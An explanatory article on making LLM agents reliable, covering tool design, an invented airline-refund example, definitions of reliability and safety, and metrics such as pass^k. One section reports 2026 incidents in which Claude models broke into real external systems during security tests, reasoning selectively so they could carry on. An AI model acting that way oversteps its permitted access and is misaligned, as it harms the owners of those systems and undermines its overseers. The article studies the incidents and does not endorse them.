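# Making LLM agents dependable: grounding, tool design and learning from logged runs

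## What an LLM agent is and where its runs go wrong

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. An LLM agent is an LLM run in a loop. It chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the run ends. The tools are ordinary software functions that do things such as search a booking database or send an email. The model is given each tool's name, description and list of inputs. Companies use agents to serve customers, write and test software, and do research.

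Agents often succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the AI testing organisation METR, gives an example involving GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. On a set of tasks, mostly in software, that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The agent can evidently do the tasks with mixed results, but not reliably. Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does its intended task, including when conditions vary in ordinary ways. Developers try to raise it by grounding the agent (making its statements and actions depend on data it has fetched or observed, and not only on what the model learned in training), giving it well-designed tools, and improving it using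 records of its real runs.

The loop of reasoning and acting dates from October 2022, when *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) prompted a Google model to alternate between written thoughts and actions. To answer questions, the model could only search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on it, or finish with an answer. Agents now do work that takes a skilled person a day or more. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading model, could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled human about 12 hours. The estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. When a run of that length fails, much more work is lost than in a failed Wikipedia search, and the agent may have changed many things along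 the way.

### The loop, one step at a time

The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It runs the loop, executes tool calls and assembles the model's input, which at the start of a run consists of the developer's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. This input must fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once.

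The model then produces an output, which may be a message to the user or a tool call. A tool call is structured text. In the format that the AI company Anthropic describes in *Handle tool calls*, it consists of an identifier, the name of the tool and the inputs. The call has no effect outside the model until other software acts on it, because "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). The harness, or in some cases the model provider's servers, runs the function and adds the result to the context window under the same identifier, or adds an error if the function failed. The model receives the whole text again and produces its next output. The loop usually ends when the model writes a message with no tool call. Developers also tend to set a hard limit, such as a maximum number of steps, in case the model never does.

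Yao and colleagues put this in notation. If o stands for an observation and a for an action, the context at step t is

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

and the agent picks its next action with probability π(aₜ | cₜ), that is, the probability of the action given the context. A written thought counts as an action too, but one that changes only the context and nothing outside it.

In the formula, the next action comes from a probability distribution, so two runs with the same starting text can diverge at any step. In an example from Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, an agent asked whether to bring an umbrella might call a weather tool, answer from general knowledge, or ask where the user is. The formula also implies that the model's only information about the run is what the context contains. If a wrong booking number gets into the context at the second step, every later action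 depends on that number, which is one way errors build up over a long task. If something is missing from the context, the model has only its training to fill the gap.

A trace is the ordered record of one run, including its model outputs, tool calls, results, errors, times and costs. It differs from the outcome, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines as the state of the environment when the run ends. Anthropic also points out that testing an agent means testing the model and the harness together. A developer can therefore change an agent's reliability without changing the model.

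Many harnesses now reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that each new data source previously needed its own custom connection. With MCP, the owner of a database or service sets up an MCP server, and any application that follows the protocol can connect to it. The Model Context Protocol project compares the standard to a USB-C port and lists Claude, ChatGPT and the code editor Visual Studio Code among the products that support it. MCP standardizes the connection but doesn't ensure that a tool is well designed, which remains its developer's responsibility.

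### Agents and workflows

Some systems that use a language model and tools don't need to be agents. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes agents from workflows by what controls the order of the steps. In a workflow, a programmer fixes the steps in code, and the model does particular jobs within them, such as categorizing an incoming message. In an agent, the model chooses the steps itself.

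Anthropic's advice is to take the simplest design that works and add complexity only when needed, which may mean building no agent at all. It says a single model call with some retrieved documents and examples is enough for many applications. Workflows are more predictable on well-defined tasks. Agents cost more, respond more slowly and can compound their own errors, so they are worth using on open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* repeats the advice and recommends that developers only add a loop in which one model call criticises another if they can measure the improvement.

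By this test, refunding an airline ticket is a borderline case. The steps hardly vary, and if customers only ever wanted refunds, a workflow would probably be the better choice. But customers also ask to move a second flight, change their minds halfway, or leave out the booking number, and a programmer can't easily script all of that in advance. Anthropic names customer support as one of the two most promising uses for agents. A design can also combine the two approaches, with an agent holding the conversation while one tool carries out the risky steps in fixed code. In *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) suggest, more speculatively, an agent that tries out different strategies during development but follows one consistent plan once customers depend on it.

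### A refund that goes right

Suppose a customer writes to an airline's agent: the airline cancelled her flight to Denver on 14 November, and she would like her money back. The case is invented, but the setting comes from τ-bench, a test in which Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline. (Shunyu Yao is the first author of both *ReAct* and *τ-bench*.) Their airline had 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, with 13 tools and a written policy for the agent to follow. The tools enforced some of the rules. Others, such as how many free bags a passenger may have, the agent had to apply for itself. A successful run of the refund might look like this:

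| Step | What the agent does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Find the booking | Calls a search tool with the customer's name, route and date | One booking: fare $420, seat fee $35, status "cancelled" |
| Read the refund policy | Calls a policy tool with the topic "cancelled flights" | If the airline cancels, it returns the fare and the seat fee |
| Compute the amount | Calls a refund calculator with the booking number and the reason code "airline_cancelled" | $455 |
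| Issue the refund | Calls a payment tool with the booking number and the amount | A confirmation number |
| Tell the customer | Writes a message with the amount and the confirmation number | Nothing; the run ends |

### Five ways it goes wrong

The customer may have a second booking to Denver, for 21 November. If the agent searches by surname alone, finds both bookings and picks the later one, it can carry out every remaining step correctly, but on the wrong ticket. Agents have also made up record numbers. In the shop half of τ-bench, Yao and colleagues found that an agent built on GPT-4o, a leading model of the time, made 0.46 calls per task with identifiers that did not exist, and one built on the older GPT-3.5 made 2.08. A real number for the wrong ticket is more dangerous than a made-up one, because the database returns an error for the made-up number but lets the real one through. Grounding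 helps prevent these mistakes. The agent should act only on a record it has fetched, and only after checking that the route and date match what the customer wrote. Asking the customer also helps. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, the airline agent must list the details of any booking change and get an explicit yes before making it. This safeguard is limited because people say yes without checking. One of the simulated shoppers in the original τ-bench approved a lamp that the agent had wrongly recommended.

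At the policy step the agent may skip the lookup and write that refunds carry a $50 processing fee, because many airlines have similar rules and the model saw them in training. This is a hallucination, meaning output that is false or unsupported by the available data but reads as fluently as a true statement. The made-up record numbers are also hallucinations. Looking facts up reduces hallucination. *ReAct* (Yao and colleagues) examined 200 answers by hand, half from a model reasoning from memory and half from one that could consult Wikipedia. Hallucination accounted for 56% of the failures from memory and none of the failures with Wikipedia. However, the model with Wikipedia scored slightly lower on those questions, 27.4% against 29.4% from memory, partly because it made more reasoning errors and partly because useless search results tended to disrupt its reasoning. On a separate fact-checking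 test, it scored higher, 60.9% against 56.3%.

A model may not use a policy even when it is in the context window. τ-bench tested this by deleting the policy from the agent's instructions. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8% on the airline tasks, but only from 61.2% to 56.8% on the shop tasks, where an agent can rely mostly on common sense. GPT-3.5's success rate on the airline tasks fell only from 10.8% to 9.6%, which suggests that it had hardly been using the policy in the first place. These models are long out of date, but deleting a document is still a good way to test whether an agent is grounded in it. Stronger models raise a different problem. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline policy of τ²-bench and got the customer a better result, which the test marked as a failure.

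The third failure is a malformed call. The refund calculator accepts two reason codes, "airline_cancelled" and "customer_cancelled", but the agent sends "flight cancelled". If the tool returns only "invalid input", the agent may calculate the refund itself and forget the seat fee. This is a tool design problem and is easy to fix. Anthropic recommends error messages that state exactly how to correct the call. A well-formed call with the wrong input is harder to detect. If the agent had sent "customer_cancelled", the calculator would have returned a smaller refund without an error. Yao and colleagues examined 36 failed runs by the GPT-4o agent in the shop and attributed 55% of them to wrong inputs or wrong information given to the customer. Typically the agent had chosen the right tool but filled in one of its inputs incorrectly.

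The agent then calls the payment tool. The payment system issues the $455 refund, but its reply gets lost, and after thirty seconds the harness reports a timeout. Nothing in the context window shows whether the refund worked, so the agent tries again and the customer receives $910. A more careful model may check first. Rabanser and colleagues injected faults of this kind into tests of 14 models and found that most handled timeouts and server crashes well, but that financial errors such as incorrect charges remained common. A blind retry is one way to cause such errors. It seems unwise to rely on the model's judgement when tool design can remove the problem. If each refund request carries a unique key, the payment system can recognise the repeat and return the original confirmation instead of paying twice.

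An agent can also get the last step wrong, even though it involves no tool. It may write that the refund is on its way when the payment tool returned an error or the agent reached its step limit while retrying. Anthropic gives the same example with a booking, where the agent may say it has booked the flight, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. For this reason, τ-bench compares the database at the end of each run with the expected state instead of relying on the agent's message. Grounding applies to this step as much as to the policy lookup, so the agent should fetch the refund's status and base its message on that.

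The third practice, learning from logged runs, matters most for failures that nobody reports. A customer who never gets the money will eventually write in again, but one who gets it twice may well keep quiet. The airline's best chance of noticing the double payment is a trace that shows two calls to the payment tool with a timeout between them. A developer who finds that pattern in several traces has good reason to add the unique key, and can use those traces to test whether it works.

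## How reliability differs from safety and trustworthiness

When the airline's agent pays a customer $910 instead of $455, an engineer may call it a reliability failure, because the agent did its task wrongly. A safety specialist may call it a safety failure, because the airline lost money. A regulator may conclude that the agent isn't trustworthy. All three could be right, because each word has its own definition, or several. A company that tests for one of these properties can therefore miss the others.

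### The classical definition

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will keep doing its job, with no failures, for a given length of time and in given conditions. Suppose a pump breaks down once in 10,000 hours on average, at a rate that doesn't change as it ages. Its probability of running for t hours without a breakdown is

R(t) = e^(−t/10,000)

which comes to about 90% for 1,000 hours. The figure is meaningful because the engineer knows what counts as a breakdown, what load the pump will carry and in what conditions it will run.

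Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that nobody can yet specify failure, the distribution of demands or the operating conditions for agents. Failure is ambiguous because an agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route. In one of their examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. No harm resulted because the caller was the account holder, but anyone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. The distribution of demands is open-ended because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and requests that no designer listed in advance. The operating conditions also change with the surrounding software, data and users.

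This argument is strongest for general-purpose agents. An airline could sample last year's refund requests, define what counts as a failure, and estimate the probability that its agent handles a typical request correctly. That estimate would be useful, but it would hold only until the airline changed its policy, its database or the model, and it would be a poor guide to rare requests.

Rabanser and colleagues say their measures are a working substitute, not a redefinition of reliability. They note that software engineers also counted defects and estimated failure rates before they had formal models. Still, the substitute changes what the word means. An agent that fails every time has zero reliability in the classical sense, but it gets a perfect score for outcome consistency in Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the same team's online results, because all its runs agree.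 This measure is useful because a developer can send tasks to people if the agent always fails on the same 40% of them, but not if it fails 40% of the time on every task. However, a high consistency score is easy to mistake for competence, so it should be reported with a success rate.

The classical definition also leaves out severity, so a misspelled name and a double payment each count as one failure.

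### Three ways of arranging the terms

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) treats reliability and safety as two attributes of dependability, which it defines as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". Reliability is the continuity of correct service, and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. The other attributes are availability (readiness for correct service), integrity (the absence of improper alterations to the system) and maintainability (the ability to undergo repairs and changes).

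They also separate faults, errors and failures, which people often use as synonyms. A fault is a cause, an error is a wrong state inside the system, and a failure occurs when the service users receive is wrong. In the double refund, one fault is that the payment tool doesn't recognise repeated requests. The error is that the agent's context window shows no completed refund, although the payment system has issued one. The failure is the second payment. The distinction is useful to developers because many errors never become failures. For example, an agent that checks the refund's status before retrying corrects the error before it causes a second payment.

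The word "catastrophic" is a weakness of this arrangement for agents. If ten thousand customers each lose $35, the total harm is serious, but no single case is a catastrophe. A second definition in the same paper partly addresses this by describing a dependable system as one that avoids failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", although someone still has to decide what is acceptable, and to whom.

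The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses trustworthiness as its umbrella term. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- validity and reliability
- safety
- security and resilience
- accountability and transparency
- explainability and interpretability
- protection of privacy
- fairness, including the management of harmful bias

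In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues judged trustworthiness and dependability to be essentially equivalent in their goals, but trustworthiness now has a considerably broader meaning. NIST treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition for the other characteristics of trustworthiness. It also sets a lower threshold for calling a system unsafe than the 2004 definition did, since the system only has to endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions.

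Because "trustworthy" covers so many properties, conflicts between them are easy to overlook. NIST acknowledges, for example, that protecting privacy can reduce accuracy, and that an analysis can reveal such a tradeoff without settling how to resolve it. A company can therefore describe its agent as trustworthy without disclosing which characteristics it tested or which it gave up. The choice of properties is also partly political. NIST lists them in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which is under revision. In July 2025 the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The term itself remains in use so far, and Sheh and Stanley (2026) apply it to NIST's planned guidance on essential services in *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*.

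Rabanser and colleagues turn the arrangement round and make safety a dimension of reliability. Their other dimensions are consistency (similar behaviour on repeated runs), robustness (stable performance despite faults and rephrased requests) and predictability (whether the agent's confidence matches its results). They use "safety" narrowly, for how often an agent breaks its operating rules and how severe the consequences are, and they leave deliberate attacks and the agent's values out of scope. The safety score is

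safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

and the overall reliability score omits it. The paper's reason is that severe violations are rare, so averaging safety with other scores would hide them. Princeton's *Methodology* gives another reason, that safety measures rule-breaking and not how reliably the agent performs its task. These reasons pull in different directions. If safety is a different kind of thing, it is odd to call it a dimension of reliability at all.

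The worry about averages also applies to the safety score. The team gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity one a weight of 1. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a low-severity one in 4% of tasks. An airline would much prefer the second agent, so it needs to see frequency and severity separately. Rabanser and colleagues do report both, but their arrangement makes it easy to overlook that an agent with an excellent overall reliability score may still be dangerous.

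| Umbrella term | What it covers | What safety means | How a double refund counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependability | Reliability, safety, availability, integrity, maintainability | No catastrophic consequences for users or the environment | A reliability failure, but hardly a safety failure |
| Trustworthiness | The seven characteristics listed above | No danger to life, health, property or the environment | A reliability failure, and arguably a safety failure, since money is property |
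| Agent reliability | Consistency, robustness, predictability, safety | Few and mild breaches of the agent's operating rules | A safety violation, which the overall score does not count directly |

The boundary between reliability and security is not fixed either. In Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), written for a government inquiry into security, members of the same team describe an agent that approves a refund on three of five identical attempts and denies it on the other two. They call this a security vulnerability because the agent enforces the company's rules unevenly, even though nobody has attacked it. Their academic paper uses a nearly identical example to illustrate inconsistency.

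### Reliable but harmful, and unreliable but harmless

Suppose the airline instructs its agent to offer vouchers for cancelled flights and never to mention that customers are entitled to cash. The agent complies on every run, however the customer phrases the request. It is consistent and robust, and it passes the safety test if the test's rules come from the airline's own policy. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent can score well while pursuing goals that conflict with what its user wants. Avižienis and colleagues partly address this by also counting it as a failure when a specification doesn't adequately describe what the system is for. That covers the airline's policy only if the airline didn't mean to hide the cash option.

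Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in a column for Communications of the ACM that reliability and safety are different properties that sometimes conflict. A chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while polluting the area around it. A gun fired in an empty desert may be both reliable and safe, but the same gun fired in a crowded mall is just as reliable and unsafe. Safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings, so engineers can't establish it by checking the parts one at a time.

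The double refund fits this argument. The payment system, the harness and the model each respond sensibly to what they receive, and the only fault is a lost reply. A developer who tested each part separately could find all of them reliable and still have a system that issues the refund twice.

One reply to Leveson is to include safety rules in the definition of the task, though this only covers rules that someone has thought of. If the plant's job is to produce chemicals without polluting, then a plant that pollutes is unreliable as well as unsafe. Leveson reports that in the hundreds of software-related accidents she has seen, the cause was virtually always unsafe requirements and never a faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe ones. Her evidence comes from systems that had accidents, so it can't show how often ordinary reliability work prevents them. But it suggests that an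 airline should worry about rules missing from its policy as well as whether the agent follows the policy.

Other parts of Leveson's column apply less well to agents. She argues that software by itself can't be unsafe, because only physical things injure people or damage property. But an agent can do harm without any release of energy, for example by emptying a bank account. Her point about systems still holds, because the harm depends on what the agent's tools can access.

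*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) extends the argument to employees, who can meet their production goals very reliably while compromising safety, particularly when managers call safety the top priority but reward speed. A developer who rewards an agent only for the number of refunds it completes may well create the same problem.

Conversely, an agent can fail often but do little damage. Rabanser and colleagues compare two file-management agents that both succeed on 80% of tasks. One occasionally misnames a folder, and the other has permanently deleted shared documents. They suggest that an agent with an even lower success rate could be preferable if all its failures were harmless. A company can make an agent safer by having it stop whenever it is unsure, but the agent is then less available. Avižienis and colleagues list availability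 and safety among the attributes that can conflict. Whether a failure is harmless also depends on the setting. An agent that stops is a nuisance if it books hotels, but could be deadly if it dispatches ambulances.

### Reliable and safe, but unfair or opaque

Suppose the agent pays every refund correctly but offers goodwill vouchers mainly to customers who write fluent English. It behaves the same way on every run, it endangers nobody, and no rule in its policy mentions language. Of the three arrangements, only NIST's has a category that covers a complaint of unfairness. A team that measures only reliability and safety would probably not look for the pattern, because finding it requires comparing groups of customers.

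Opacity makes the other properties harder to establish. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the agent's tool calls were justified. An agent might have paid the right refund by reading the current policy, or by guessing at a rule that happened to match. Only the agent that read the policy is likely to be right after the policy changes. NIST observes that a transparent system isn't necessarily accurate or fair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque one is. Opacity is therefore also a problem for dependability, which by definition requires that trust in the system be justified.

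### A hard case from 2026

Real incidents are harder to classify. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models entered other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The instructions also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly referred to the internet as a simulation.

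After a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning roughly that the models acted against what their developers intended. It identified biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence selectively in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. The investigators restarted one model at various points in its original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These tests are much better evidence than the model's own account of its beliefs, and Anthropic concedes that its July description relied too heavily on such accounts.

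In one sense the models were too reliable. Their runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and Anthropic found no sign that they had any goal beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they had done. Each vocabulary describes a different part of the incident. Avižienis and colleagues would call the open internet connection a fault. Under Leveson's approach, the hazard would be the combination of the connection, the vague instructions and a capable model running without its usual safeguards. On the Princeton measures, breaking into a system without permission would be a safety violation, but the overall reliability score would stay largely unchanged.

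How the incidents are labelled affects how to fix them. If they were operational failures, isolating the tests from the internet would be enough, and Anthropic believes that isolation would have prevented them. But it also believes its models should behave well when other protections fail, which requires changes to training. That seems right, since an agent in ordinary use will eventually encounter a misconfigured system. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

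### Systematic and random error

It also matters whether an agent would make the same mistake again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error into a systematic part and a random part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how widely results scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes follow no consistent direction.

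Suppose the airline owes $455 and runs its agent many times on the same request. One version of the agent always omits the $35 seat fee and pays $420. Its bias is $35 and its variance is zero, so its error is 35² = 1,225 and its error-incoherence is 0. Another version pays $420 half the time and $490 the other half. Its average is correct, its variance is 1,225, and its error-incoherence is 1. The two versions have the same total error but need different repairs. A clearer instruction about seat fees may fix the first, while combining several answers helps with the second. Hägele and colleagues found that variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they combined, while bias stayed the same. They warn that combining is often impractical for actions, which an agent usually can't undo. The airline can still have the agent calculate the refund ten times and average the results before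 paying once.

The experiments used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and two of OpenAI's reasoning models, and usually took at least 30 samples per question. The tasks covered science, programming and AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors. This could be because harder tasks take longer, so the researchers also compared runs of the same task. The random share was substantially larger in runs of above-median length, though these succeeded about as often as shorter ones. Model size had no uniform effect. In one model family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, although the latter trend was noisy.

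Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion calls for caution, partly because error-incoherence is a ratio and can rise while the total number of errors falls. Systematic error is also not the same as a wrong goal, since an agent that always forgets the seat fee may just have poor instructions. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe the models' training objectives suited the tasks. They expect that systematic error could come to dominate where the training objective is itself wrong.

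The 2026 incidents show signs of both systematic and random error. One Claude model attacked the same real target in four separate runs, and in a simulated version of another incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. These errors look more systematic than random. A different model stopped its attack as soon as it recognised that the systems were real, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points, it continued the attack in most runs, so its good behaviour may have been luck. Four incidents that investigators found by searching for harm can't show which kind of error is more common.

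Random error is easier to notice than systematic error because it makes repeated runs disagree. Systematic error affects every run the same way, so it can be found only by comparing the results with the correct answer. If the agent always leaves out a seat fee and the answer key omits it too, the comparison won't reveal the error.

### Trusting and relying

"Trustworthy" also suggests that people can trust an agent, and philosophers disagree about whether they can. They usually start by distinguishing trust from mere reliance. In her 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them. For Baier, trust means relying on someone's goodwill, so a person can betray us in a way that a stopped clock can't.

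Mark Ryan argues in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that AI systems have no emotions and can't bear responsibility for what they do, so people can only rely on them. He says trust properly belongs to the people and organisations behind the system. Rabanser and colleagues recount a Canadian case that supports his point about responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. When he sued, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages. Talking about trusting an agent can make people forget that the company is responsible for it.

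C. Thi Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), defends a kind of trust that needs no goodwill. To trust something in this sense is to rely on it without questioning whether it is reliable, as a climber relies on a rope. People can trust agents in this way, and the danger is that they do so too soon. Ryan could accept that people stop checking an agent's work, and Nguyen doesn't have to hold that the agent owes them anything, so the two views conflict less than they seem to. But reserving the word "trust" for people makes it easy to overlook how readily users rely on an agent without questioning it.

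For a developer, the most practical definition of trust is probably that of Avižienis and colleagues, who call it "accepted dependence" and add that the acceptance may be unthinking or even unwilling. By their measure, one system trusts another to the extent that it has no means of tolerating the other's failures. An airline that can't detect or reverse a wrong refund is trusting its agent completely, even if its managers would say they don't trust it at all.

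## How reliability is measured

Suppose an airline tests two agents on the same tasks. One always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of solving each task. Many benchmarks run each task once and report the share of successes, so they would give both agents about the same score. Telling the agents apart requires running each task several times.

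Two measures bring it out. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent solves a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks. A third measure, outcome consistency, is (2p − 1)² averaged over tasks. For a single task it equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time.

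| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 60% | 60% |
| pass@8 | 60% | 99.9% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 1.7% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |

pass@k is the right measure when someone can cheaply check the attempts and keep a good one, as a programmer can with code that has automatic tests. An airline can't issue eight refunds and keep the best, so it needs pass^k, which τ-bench introduced for this kind of work.

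The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is large in practice. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% on all ten. It succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks, so a user couldn't count on it for those.

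### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

In practice nobody knows p. A developer knows only that the agent succeeded c times in n runs of a task. The standard estimate of pass^k is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. In words, it is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. The matching estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

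If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, the standard estimate of pass^8, the probability that eight runs all succeed, is 1/45, or 2.2%. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one leaves out both failures. A simpler calculation raises the observed success rate of 80% to the eighth power, which gives 16.8%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains why this shortcut is too high on average. It amounts to drawing eight runs with replacement, so the same success can count several times. Raising the rate to the eighth power also means that lucky samples raise the average estimate by more than unlucky ones lower it. If the true success rate is 80%, pass^8 is 16.8%. Over many sets of ten runs, the standard estimate would average 16.8%, while the shortcut would average about 29%.

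The standard estimate is right on average, but it varies widely on a single task. In the same example, it is 0 after seven successes, 2.2% after eight, 20% after nine and 100% after ten. A developer should therefore average it over many tasks, or use many more runs than k. The estimate should be calculated for each task before averaging, because raising the first agent's overall 60% success rate to the eighth power would give 1.7%, when its true pass^8 is 60%.

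### Why identical inputs give different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token, which should make every run identical. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it, and runs still differed.

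They attribute this to arithmetic on the model provider's servers. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 equals 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) equals 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. A server processes many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size and the scheduling of work on the chip can both change the order of additions. The effect is normally tiny, but if two tokens have almost the same score, it can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Near-ties like this are more likely to occur in a long agent run than in a short one.

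The rest of the variation comes from outside the model. Web pages change, programs respond at different speeds, and in τ-bench another language model plays the customer. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried to remove variation from the model itself by running three openly available models at temperature zero, with software that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch. With this setup, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still solved noticeably fewer tasks three times out of three than on an average run. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop, pass^3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped from 61.2% to 55.7%.

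Making a model deterministic doesn't make an agent reliable. A deterministic agent that produces a bad plan will repeat it every time it is given the same input. Customers also word their requests differently, so the airline's agent would rarely receive identical inputs.

### The Princeton metrics

Rabanser and colleagues propose twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, for their four dimensions of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

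Consistency covers outcomes, actions and resources. Outcome consistency is the (2p − 1)² formula above. For actions there are two scores, which Princeton University calculates from successful runs only, because failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons. The distribution score compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, using a standard measure of the difference between distributions called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The sequence score compares their order:

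sequence score = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer run)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. Suppose one refund run finds the booking, reads the policy, calculates the amount and pays, and another reads the policy before finding the booking. The distribution score is 1, but the edit distance is 2 and each run has four steps, so the sequence score is 0.5. Both runs are good, so a low sequence score isn't always a fault, though it matters more to an auditor who has to check that the agent followed a procedure.

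Resource consistency depends on the coefficient of variation (CV) of quantities such as cost and time, meaning the standard deviation divided by the mean:

resource consistency = e^(−average CV)

If refunds cost 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the coefficient of variation (CV) for cost is 0.5, which would give a score of 0.61.

Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

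robustness = min(changed accuracy / normal accuracy, 1)

Robustness is the ratio of an agent's accuracy under altered conditions to its normal accuracy. The alterations are faults in the tools, changes to the format of data and tools, and rewording of the request. An agent that solves few tasks can still score perfectly if its accuracy doesn't drop under these conditions. On the leaderboard of Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and scores 1.00 for robustness to faults.

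For predictability, the researchers ask the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the actual rate of success. To measure it, they sort the tasks into bins by confidence and subtract the average gap from 1:

calibration = 1 − Σ (share of tasks in the bin × |success rate − average confidence|)

Discrimination is the ability of the scores to rank successes above failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. A third metric, based on the Brier score, combines the two:

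Brier metric = 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues illustrate it with two agents that review code. One always reports 70% confidence, while the other reports 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both are right 70% of the time, the first is perfectly calibrated but has a discrimination of 0.5, no better than guessing. The second has a calibration of about 0.88 and perfect discrimination. The Brier metric gives the first 0.79 and the second 0.97, and the second is clearly the more useful agent, because a developer could send every low-confidence review to a person.

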